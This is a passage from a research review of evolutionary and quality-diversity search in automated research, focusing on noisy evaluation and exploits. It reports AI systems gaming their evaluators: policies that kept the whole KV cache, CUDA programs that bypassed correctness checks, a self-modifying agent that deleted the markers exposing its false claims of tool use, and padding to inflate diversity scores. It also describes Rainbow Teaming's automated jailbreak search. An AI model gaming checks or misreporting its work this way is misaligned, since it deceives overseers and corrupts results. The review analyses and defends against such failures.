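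All three searches lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the 2024 and 2025 problems, while majority voting lost only about 5. The 2025 competition was probably harder, which could explain the loss for majority voting but not the extra loss for the searches. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the selected scaffolds ten times on the 2024 problems, the accuracies were lower than those recorded during the searches, because the scaffolds had been selected partly for lucky scores. On the 2025 problems, all the selected scaffolds did worse than majority voting.

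A rough calculation suggests that luck could account for the whole difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to 0.5 points takes about 60 runs per question. The searches used three, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √(60/3) = 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest measured accuracy among them would be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. That is close to the extra loss, although real differences between the scaffolds would reduce this estimate.

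Maintaining variety didn't protect the evolutionary systems. In the repeated tests, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the simple baseline's scaffold on a single run, so the two were indistinguishable. This is unsurprising, because each search ended by choosing its highest-scoring scaffold.

Running every scaffold 60 times per question would cost more than 20 times as much as the usual procedure. It is cheaper to test all scaffolds briefly and then retest the top fifth more thoroughly. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test. They also chose the winner by the probability that one run of a scaffold would beat one run of each of its rivals, instead of by the highest average.

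Two imaginary scaffolds illustrate the difference. The first always gets 20% of the answers right. The second gets 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise, for an average of 20.8%. The second has the higher average, but the first scores higher 90% of the time. Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to run a scaffold thousands of times should probably care about the average.

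With both changes, the simple baseline found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the 2025 problems. Retesting seems worthwhile, although the two changes were made together, so this result doesn't isolate its effect. But the improved scaffold only matched majority voting with ten answers, which requires no search.

A lucky result can hold up on a second test. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal activity of Google's Gemini model. Probes with the same design varied a lot depending on their random starting values. Picking the best probe on validation data also gave better results on separate test data, because a lucky start had produced a better probe, and a trained probe keeps its weights. A research system that only needs a finished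 model can therefore reasonably train many and keep the best, but to find a training method that will work again, it has to average over several starts.

The same team used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs, scoring each by its error rates. One of these designs outperformed the other probes on test data that deliberately differed from the training and validation data. A search guided by an imperfect score can therefore produce results that hold up on a harder test.

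### An archive full of fooling images

Retesting catches entries that scored well by luck, because they are unlikely to score as well again. It does not catch exploits, which score just as well every time, so an exploit would keep its place in the archive even after 512 reruns.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, showed how completely exploits can fill an archive. They ran MAP-Elites against a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, such as starfish or school bus. Each class was a cell, and the score was the network's confidence that an image belonged to that class. In one version, the images came from small pattern-generating networks of the kind Picbreeder used.

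For many classes, the search produced images that the classifier identified with very high confidence but that people couldn't recognize. The median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 88%. Many images contained some feature of the class but not the object itself. The "school bus" image, for example, was a pattern of yellow and black stripes.

This archive was excellent by the usual measures because it covered the whole grid, had a high QD-score, and contained images that looked very different from each other. That variety didn't protect against fooling images, because the classifier had a weakness in nearly every class and MAP-Elites searched each class separately, looking for that weakness. A search for the single highest confidence would have returned one fooling image instead of hundreds.

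Nguyen and his colleagues then tried to fix the evaluator by adding the fooling images to its training data as a new class. This helped a lot for a network trained on photographs, where the median confidence in newly evolved images fell to about 12%. But with a simpler network that recognized handwritten digits, the search kept finding new images that the network misclassified with near-total confidence, even after several rounds of retraining.

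An archive full of exploits is the right result when the purpose is to find flaws. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to look for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The descriptors were the type of harm and the style of attack. A second language model judged whether a new prompt worked better than the one already in its cell. More than 90% of the resulting prompts succeeded against each model tested, and training a model on such prompts made it considerably safer. The variety was useful because developers need to know about many weaknesses rather than only the worst one.

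A research group could test its own evaluator in the same way before relying on it, by searching for programs or reports that score highly but fail a stricter check, and sorting them by type of flaw. This works only if a stricter check exists, at least for a few cases. Rainbow Teaming also depends on its judge, and a prompt that misleads the judge will enter the archive without being a real attack.

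### Two failures in one research project

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from automated research. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores information about every token (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. An eviction policy saves space by choosing which tokens to drop. Poudel, Wu and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for better policies and scored them by how well the model still answered questions about the text.

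In one experiment, four runs of 500 iterations each started from the same simple policy but used different settings for variety, including the number of islands and how randomly the language model wrote code. Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to drop 88% of the cache, almost matching the 95.7 the model scored with nothing dropped. This was suspiciously good, and when Poudel and colleagues checked, they found that both policies kept every token. A small code change had removed the step that discards tokens, and the evaluator never checked how many were left.

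The researchers corrected this step in both policies and scored them again under the same conditions.

| Policy, dropping 88% of the cache | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing dropped, for comparison | 95.7 |
| Project's final policy | 84.6 |
| Best earlier hand-designed policy | 70.6 |
| First cheating policy, corrected | 68.2 |
| Second cheating policy, corrected | 27.0 |

One of the two apparent winners turned out to be worse than every hand-designed method in the comparison. The exploit had hidden its poor choice of tokens, because the choice makes no difference when a policy keeps everything. The run that produced this policy had the largest population and the most islands of the four, so those settings didn't prevent the exploit, but four runs are too few to show whether they made it more or less likely.

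The second failure was more damaging. In a longer run with 12 islands, the search reached a legitimate policy at iteration 1,073. It scored 90.7, within about half a point of the project's final policy, while dropping 83% of the cache. By iteration 1,264, a policy that again kept the whole cache had replaced it as the run's best, with a score of 95.6. Poudel and colleagues report that the search had not retained the legitimate policy, and they went back to iteration 1,073 for their result.

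This time, the language model changed a part of the program that was supposed to be off limits. Comments in the file marked which lines it could edit, but the prompt didn't mention the restriction and OpenEvolve didn't enforce it. The researchers had assumed the markers worked.

They responded by adding a rule to the evaluator. A policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens counts as invalid and gets no score, so it can't enter the archive. Such a rule is easy to add and exact for a known flaw, but it doesn't help with flaws that nobody has thought of. In this project, people noticed the problem only because the scores were almost the best possible, so a policy that cheated a little less might have passed as a discovery.

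### Exploits in other research systems

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months, and several published papers on their results. Exploits were a frequent problem, even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function. One user said that when the search seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". Another described a program that changed what "length" meant for a list, so the evaluator measured it incorrectly.

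Before each experiment, a separate language-model agent checked the set-up for weaknesses that had led to earlier exploits. Users found this helpful, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the search. Users usually handled these by running a short experiment, looking at the results, closing the loophole and starting again. Most users looked at the mathematical objects that the programs produced, often as pictures, rather than reading the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. A mathematician can recognize an absurd arrangement of points much faster than a bug in the code. The study relied on interviews and messages and didn't count exploits, so it doesn't show what share of experiments they affected.

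In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes fast programs for graphics chips. Sakana claimed that many of them ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. The system stored its best programs in an archive to build on later, and the company published more than 17,000 that it described as verified. Outside programmers soon found that some of the most impressive ones didn't do the required calculation, and at least one was slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way around the check for correct results. The same faulty evaluator had guided the search and verified the archive, so the number of verified programs was weak evidence of how many were sound.

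*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Its archive, which has no grid, keeps every new version that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A version is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has had few offspring. The agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

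To see what the archive contributed, the researchers ran the system without one, so that each new agent was a modification of the latest. The final score was only slightly above the starting score. This is evidence that keeping old agents helps, but it is a weak test of whether variety helps. Without an archive, an agent that damages its own ability to edit code passes the damage on to all of its successors. Returning to the best agent so far would prevent that without a varied archive.

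In a separate case study, the researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its agent, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as one for running tests, when it hadn't. The evaluator detected these false claims by looking for markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the evaluator had nothing to detect. The researchers discovered this by reading the changes that had led to that version. The archive had preserved the full line of descent, which made the exploit easier to trace but didn't stop it from scoring well.

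*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Lehman and Clune, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behavior by AI systems, from exploits to real discoveries. It argues that the same search process produces both, and that powerful language models can make the exploits worse. This fits the cases above, but people report surprising results and not the thousands of runs in which nothing odd happened. Anecdotes can show that exploits occur in systems with archives, but not how often they occur or whether they are more or less common there than in a simple loop that keeps the top scorer.

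### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tries to stop exploits from spreading. After a program gets its score, a second coding agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the agent flags an exploit, Vesper excludes the program from the set of possible parents, however high its score.

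This addresses the right stage of the process, because an exploit is only a single bad candidate until it has offspring, which can take over cell after cell. Unlike a fixed rule about the number of tokens, an inspection might also catch an exploit that nobody anticipated.

The study tested the inspection step on one problem, placing 26 circles in a 1-by-1 square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It compared runs with and without inspection, using a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model to write the programs. In some runs, the model could also look up the results of earlier attempts. Each row of the table combines two runs per condition, all with the same token budget.

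| Model that wrote the programs | Programs per run without / with inspection | Share flagged | Best valid score without / with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | 452 / 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex, with earlier results | 742 / 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 / 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 110 / 101 | 0% | 2.63586 / 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini, with earlier results | 90 / 87 | 0% | 2.63598 / 2.61232 |

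Without inspection, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88, so those scores must have come from exploits. The weaker model's uninspected runs contained no impossible scores, so it plausibly didn't cheat. The study concludes that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models on one problem are weak evidence for a general rule.

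There is less evidence that inspection improved the search. *Effective Harness Engineering* claims that inspection helped the stronger model, but in the published figures, the best valid score with inspection was the same in one comparison and lower in the other. For the weaker model, it was lower in both. Inspection uses tokens that could have gone toward new programs, and with the stronger model it reduced the number of new programs by about a quarter. With only two runs per condition, the differences in score could easily be due to chance.

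The uninspected runs did surprisingly well, given that Vesper chooses 70% of its parents from the top fifth by score, where the exploits would be. The search may have found good arrangements before the exploits spread. A coding agent may also have recognized that its parent was an exploit and written something legitimate instead. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

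Exploits were also easy to detect in this problem. The researchers could remove the false results from the uninspected runs by rejecting every score above 3. Inspection would be most useful for scores from a language-model judge, which have no such limit.

The study's most important omission is the inspector's error rate. It reports how many programs the inspector flagged, but not how many of those were exploits or how many exploits the inspector missed. To measure this, people would have to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged programs. False alarms would be especially harmful in a search for new ideas, because an unusual but legitimate program may look suspicious.

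Exploits that the inspector misses could become more common as the search continues. If it catches obvious exploits but misses subtle ones, only the subtle ones can have offspring, and the search will gradually favor programs that get past both the scoring script and the inspector. Checking the inspector once at the start of a run would not reveal this, so people would need to keep checking samples of the programs it approves.

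## Can research ideas be sorted by difference without that measure being gamed?

To sort research ideas in an archive, someone has to choose a descriptor, the set of features used to tell ideas apart. Programs have measurable features such as length and running time, but an untried idea is only text. Any descriptor also gives the search a second score that it can raise without producing anything of value.

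### Choosing descriptors for ideas

Suppose a system looks for ways to stop language models from making up facts, and it has produced these four invented proposals.

| Proposal | Method | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Train the model to admit when it is unsure | Medical |
| B | Train the model to admit when it is unsure | Legal |
| C | Have the model check its answers against documents | Medical |
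| D | Proposal A, rewritten in the vocabulary of psychology | Medical |

An archive sorted by topic puts A, C and D in one cell and keeps only the highest scorer, so it may lose C, the only proposal that uses documents. An archive sorted by method keeps C but makes A and B compete, which is a loss if their method works on legal questions and fails on medical ones. D belongs with A under either rule, but it will be placed there only if whoever assigns the categories recognizes the old idea behind the new vocabulary.

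*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses two sets of categories, research paradigm and type of contribution, to measure how varied a model's ideas are. On a scale from 0 to 1, its model NIGHT-8B scored 0.943 for coverage of research paradigms, compared with 0.738 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, a difference of about 1.4 of the seven paradigms. Coverage of contribution types rose less, from 0.370 to 0.425. Categories are easy to read and a person can check them, but someone has to write the list in advance, and a new kind of research might not fit any entry.

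In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) similarly complain that handwritten descriptors limit quality-diversity algorithms for robots to the kinds of variety the designer thought of. Their system instead derives descriptors from behavior, by recording which situations a controller gets into and what it does there, and turning the record into a long list of numbers. It keeps the few combinations of those numbers that vary most across the archive, giving more weight to high-scoring controllers, and updates them as the archive grows. An untested research idea has no behavior to record, so this approach could work only after someone has run the experiment.

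Text embeddings can measure how different ideas are without a list of categories or an experiment. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, measures the diversity of a set as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs. This measure is weak because the vector reflects everything in the text. Proposals A and C may look close because both discuss medicine, while D may look new because it uses words borrowed from psychology.

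In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by embedding a description of the idea instead of the whole work. Their system, an add-on to evolutionary program searches such as OpenEvolve, requires the language model to state each new program's strategy in plain language before writing the code. The system embeds these statements and sorts them into five clusters. The prompt for the next program includes one strategy from the parent's cluster and one from another cluster chosen at random. Where the test cases are known, the system prioritizes strategies whose programs solve cases that the parent fails.

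That last step uses a good descriptor, because two programs that fail on different cases behave differently. That descriptor isn't available when the evaluator returns only a single number, and the system then prefers the highest scorer in each cluster. The model also writes the strategy statement for its own program, so the clusters are only as accurate as that description. The clusters determine which strategies the model sees, but the underlying search still picks the parents as before, so a weak but unusual strategy doesn't get the protection that a MAP-Elites cell would give it.

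*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to choose which differences between programs count. A language model compares pairs of programs with very different scores and suggests features that might explain the gap, such as a particular optimization step. Another model labels every stored program, and the system keeps a feature only if enough programs have each of its values and it separates high scores from low ones. The system then requests new programs with a chosen feature added or removed. On 11 mathematical tasks, these features predicted the order of the scores better than code length did, which is a fair reason to criticize archives sorted by code length.

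But a feature that passes this test describes what the evaluator rewards. If some programs cheat, "contains the cheat" would separate the scores extremely well, and the system would try adding the cheat to more programs. The label would at least be in plain language, so a person might notice it.

### Original ideas and varied sets

A system can make each idea more unusual and still produce a less varied set. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tested an agent that revised every product idea twice to make it bolder. The set scored 0.575 for diversity, although the researchers had expected the revisions to increase it. When a person picked the problem and the AI proposed the solution, the score was 0.739, and people working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. A likely reason is that the model revised every idea toward the same kind of boldness.

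A system can also try many different things that are all fairly ordinary. The AI Scientist carries research from an idea to a written paper. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several idea generators and found that the AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ideas, although the idea stages of such end-to-end systems produced the most feasible proposals. *FML-bench* measured how widely agents explored while working on machine-learning tasks and found that the AI Scientist explored much more widely than Claude Code. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other.

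Novelty ratings therefore can't stand in for a measure of variety, though researchers often report them as evidence for systems that are supposed to produce varied ideas. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, which simulates a community of scientists who discuss ideas. VirSci's novelty score was 5.24, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent version of the AI Scientist. Its best configuration had eight agents, five rounds of discussion and a diversity setting of 50%. The 0.3-point difference is small, and the score measures how new the ideas look, not how much they differ from each other.

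*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each increased the variety of ideas. Its evidence about quality is weaker because GPT-4 was the only judge, which the paper warns may be circular. Counting a group's proposals can also overstate their variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats proposals as products of the agents' shared history, not as independent samples. For example, ten agents that have read each other's drafts may produce ten proposals containing only three or four distinct ideas.

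### Difference is a second proxy

A measure of difference is a proxy for having ideas that really differ, and selecting on it can break that link. The clearest demonstration comes from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They wanted to counter a common side effect of reinforcement learning, which is that a model trained for high rewards gives nearly the same answer every time. For each prompt, their method samples k answers, embeds them, and trains the model to increase

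total reward of the k answers + α × log det(L + I)

Here L is the matrix of similarities between every pair of answers, I is the identity matrix, added to keep the logarithm finite, and α sets how much diversity counts. The determinant (det) is larger when the answers' vectors point in many independent directions. A further term keeps the model close to its original version.

A simpler measure is the average distance between answers, but a model can maximize it by grouping its answers into two clusters. The table shows this for four answers, using 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance.

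| Four answers | Average distance | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 0 | 5 |
| Two copies each of two opposite answers | 1.33 | 5 |
| Four unrelated answers | 1 | 16 |

By average distance, the two clusters beat four unrelated answers. The determinant rates them no higher than four copies of the same answer.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 recommendations. With reward alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times. When they added average distance, 85 of the recommendations were for New Orleans or Asheville. With the determinant instead, the model named 11 cities, though three of them made up 86 of the recommendations. A search that optimizes sets of research ideas for average distance is likely to have the same two-cluster problem.

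The determinant failed in a different way on grade-school math problems. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started on an unrelated question about a sum of powers of five. This padding raised the diversity score, which covered the whole text, without lowering the reward.

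The researchers tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that off-topic text would receive less reward. The model then padded its answers with text that looked related. After solving a problem about how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it made up another about how long he walks his dog. The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the check of the final answer with a reward model that rated the entire response. They list the reliance on a reward model as a limitation, because many reasoning tasks have a reliable check of the answer but no good reward model.

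Gaming wasn't inevitable. With the reward model in place, the trained model solved 76.3% of the math problems on one attempt, about the same as the 76.8% for ordinary training, and its success rate with ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. That suggests some of the added variety was useful. But putting more emphasis on diversity can lower quality. When Chen and colleagues reduced the weight on I to a tenth on a set of general instructions, the share of four-word sequences that were unique rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality of a single answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

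Padding a proposal with unrelated text could make it look new to an archive, even if no model is trained on the difference measure. Suppose the embedding of a text is roughly the average of the embeddings of its parts, and unrelated material doubles a proposal's length. The padded version then has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the original, and two copies with different padding have a similarity of only 0.5. If the archive counts anything below 0.8 as new, a single idea could fill it. Using the measure to select proposals for storage encourages padding less than training a model on it does, but a search that generates new proposals from archived ones would still come to favor padding.

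*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives each proposal fixed fields such as title, hypothesis and method. An archive could sensibly embed only the hypothesis and method and limit their length, which would leave less room for filler. This would not help with proposal D, which restates A's hypothesis in other words.

Dropping the research-value score doesn't avoid the problem. Sheth and colleagues point out that designers of open-ended systems still create implicit incentives by how they structure the search, and they may get these wrong. A descriptor is one of those incentives. If a designer sorts ideas by scientific field, the search will favor ideas in neglected fields whether or not anyone needs them.

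### Asking a language model what is interesting

People can often tell that an idea is a trivial variation even when they can't write down a rule for it. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) propose using a language model to imitate this judgment. Citing Goodhart's law, they argue that researchers have tried many formulas for novelty and interestingness, but that optimizing them tends to produce results that satisfy the formula but not its purpose. Language models are trained on a huge amount of text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring, so they may have learned the concept without anyone defining it.

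OMNI chooses practice tasks for an agent in a simulated world. It first measures learning progress by comparing the agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average, and gives more practice to tasks whose success rate is changing. This rules out tasks that are far too hard or already easy, but not pointless ones, since an agent can make steady progress at collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI therefore tells a language model which tasks the agent does well and asks which others would be interesting to learn next. It multiplies the practice weight of tasks the model labels boring by 0.001.

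The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, mostly repeats that changed only a number, and 1,023 impossible for the agent. They ran each method ten times for 100 million steps and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the system chose practice tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
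|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and the model's judgment | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The model's judgment helped even with the boring tasks, probably because skills from the interesting ones carried over. Using it worked almost as well as using a perfect list of which tasks were interesting. It also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", or combinations of two interesting tasks. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned eight tasks with OMNI and four with learning progress alone.

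These are good results for a hard problem, but they don't show that the model's judgment escapes Goodhart's law. The experimenters planted the boring tasks themselves, and most people would recognize them at a glance. More importantly, the list of tasks was fixed, so no tasks were reworded to get past the judge, and there was no reward for wording that did. Both could happen when one language model writes research proposals and another judges them.

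A later experiment in the same study replaced the fixed list with new tasks that GPT-4 suggested for a robot in a simulated kitchen, along with code to check whether the robot had completed them. The robot learned more tasks this way than it did with random tasks. But GPT-4 now both suggested the tasks and judged which were interesting. The comparison also counted only how many tasks the robot learned, so it didn't test whether a person would find them worthwhile.

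*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a separate check. After generating a task, the system finds the most similar tasks in its archive and asks a model whether the new one is interesting by comparison, much as a researcher searches the literature before publishing. This check would probably catch proposal D if proposal A were already in the archive. But accepted tasks also serve as starting points for later ones, so if the model wrongly judges a task interesting, it can misjudge the tasks derived from it in the same way.

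The argument against formulas applies at least partly to models, because a trained model is also a fixed rule that turns an input into a verdict. The rule is much richer and harder to write down, but a search can exploit a rule without a description of it. MAP-Elites, for example, fooled a trained image classifier with striped "school buses." However, the reward model that scored whole responses did stop the padding that had defeated two simpler measures. A model's judgment seems to rule out the simplest exploits, though nobody knows how well it would resist a long search aimed at it.

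A language model may also be a poor judge of novelty to begin with. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers overemphasize technical validity and underemphasize novelty compared with expert reviewers. Judging the variety of a set is a different task, on which Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with people using 18 prompts. Both generally rated the answers from the new method as more diverse than those from ordinary training. The study describes the two sets of ratings as highly correlated, but the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.4. That is enough to tell which of two methods produces more varied answers on average, but not to decide which of two similar proposals should enter an archive.

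### Ratings before and after the experiment

Human experts also have trouble judging untested ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested whether those ratings held after the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing which ideas came from the model. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

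| Rating | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78, 4.73 | 4.91, 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65, 3.90 | 4.40, 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00, 4.13 | 4.83, 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38, 3.41 | 4.60, 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four ratings. Afterward, the AI ideas ranked below the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 ideas, that difference isn't statistically significant. We can safely conclude that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

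For most ratings, scores from before the experiment correlated only weakly with scores from afterward, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. An archive that kept the AI idea rated most exciting beforehand in each cell could therefore have kept some of the worse ones.

The fall in the novelty rating is especially relevant to descriptors, because novelty is supposed to be visible in the proposal. The ideas hardly changed. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, whereas reviewers of the papers could see the results, missing comparisons and high costs. Some proposals also included more than was practical. In one, native speakers and cultural experts were to judge a model's output, which reviewers found exciting, but the researcher used a language model instead to save money. Six AI ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this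 way, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

The way the system chose its ideas may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking model and the human reviewers favored the same features of a text, the tournament would have selected for those features, and they would have inflated the reviewers' ratings. The study didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a more varied shortlist would have helped only by including some ideas that were less polished and more likely to work.

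### Does variety lead to better results?

Some evidence suggests that agents with more varied ideas do better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench. *FML-bench* found that when different agents used the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to get better results. When the same agent ran on different language models, diversity was not decisive, and the models' skill at reasoning and coding also mattered. The agents in *FML-bench* differ in many ways besides diversity, so the comparison between agents doesn't show that making a given agent explore more widely would improve its results.

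In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluated ideas with experiments instead of ratings. Their system turns written ideas into code, runs the code and returns the measured result. One task was to improve the training of a small model for math problems, from a baseline accuracy of 48.0%. The other was to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given quality, from a baseline of 35.9 minutes.

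Their evolutionary search used two kinds of prompts instead of cells or a measure of difference. In each round, one kind asked a language model to combine the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the other showed it a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The split was even at first, and the share of new directions shrank over time. Within ten rounds, the search reached 69.4% on the math task, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course. It cut the training time on the other task to 19.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for human experts.

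They also used the measured results as rewards to train the idea generator itself with reinforcement learning. This improved the average idea but not the best one. The generator converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

A method that raises the average score by removing variety can harm research even when the score is exact. Suppose one kind of idea always scores 55, while another scores 40 nine times out of ten and 80 otherwise, for an average of 44. Training on average reward favors the first kind. But research usually resembles testing many ideas to find one good result, and the second kind is better for that, because testing 50 of them gives a more than 99% chance that at least one will score 80.

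This is a good reason to keep the idea generator from collapsing, but it isn't a controlled comparison of varied and unvaried search, because the evolutionary runs used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, while reinforcement learning used the smaller Qwen3-30B. The evolutionary search also beat repeated sampling with the same budget of up to 240 ideas, but the sampled ideas may have been just as varied. The search added feedback from earlier experiments. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while the other two models leveled off early.

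Running the experiment doesn't rule out exploits either. Several times during development, ideas changed the attention mechanism in ways that gave the model access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this.

SEAEVO comes closest to testing sorting by idea, because Luo and colleagues compared the same program searches with and without their additions. The additions improved performance in most settings, and by an average of 20.6% across four problems in computer systems. But the full system also made the model diagnose the parent's weaknesses and gave it regular summaries of which strategies had stopped improving, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the clusters. Each configuration ran only three times.

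All of these program searches measured their final results with the same score that had guided the search. None of the studies described here kept the best research idea in each MAP-Elites cell and then measured the value of the research that followed. Testing this would require drawing two shortlists of equal size from the same pool of ideas, one with the best idea of each kind and one with the top scorers overall, and carrying out the ideas on both. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* shows that this is possible with human researchers, but its 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of expert work.

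## When does a varied shortlist help a later, better test?

Archives look most useful when a search uses a fast score to build a shortlist and a slower, more accurate test to pick the winner. The score then only has to get a good candidate onto the list, not rank the best one first. The earlier arithmetic on re-testing elites suggested that a varied list helps when the score's errors differ between cells. The best experimental evidence for this comes from experiments with a damaged robot.

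### A robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot an archive of gaits to try if it was damaged. Robots usually diagnose the damage and switch to a plan engineers prepared for it, which fails if nobody foresaw that kind of damage.

They built the archive in a physics simulator. Each gait had 36 parameters that set the size and timing of the joint movements, and its score was the distance the simulated robot walked in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, in steps of 25 percentage points, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of these cells in 40 million evaluations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

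The researchers then damaged the real robot, which searched the archive as follows.

1. Treat each gait's simulated speed as an uncertain prediction of its real speed.
2. Try the gait with the highest prediction, after adding a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. Measure the real speed, and correct the predictions for that gait and similar ones.
4. Repeat until one of the tested gaits reaches at least 90% of the highest current prediction, or until 20 trials have passed.

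The correction in step 3 uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs:

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(measured speeds − simulated speeds)

Here P(x) is the simulated speed of gait x, k lists the similarity of x to each gait tried so far, and K holds the similarities among those tried gaits, plus a small term for measurement noise. After a single trial, a gait's predicted speed changes by roughly the error in that trial times the gait's similarity to the one tested. The table applies the published settings to three invented gaits, with speeds in meters per second.

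| Gait | Similarity to tested gait | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested gait, measured at 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| One leg's ground time differs by 25 points | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| One leg's ground time differs by 100 points | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The robot would try the third gait next, although the simulator had ranked it last. A single failure counts against all similar gaits, so the robot doesn't have to test each one.

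Cully and colleagues ran 240 of these searches on the real robot, 40 for each condition. The table gives speeds in meters per second, with medians for the gaits the robot found.

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
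| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

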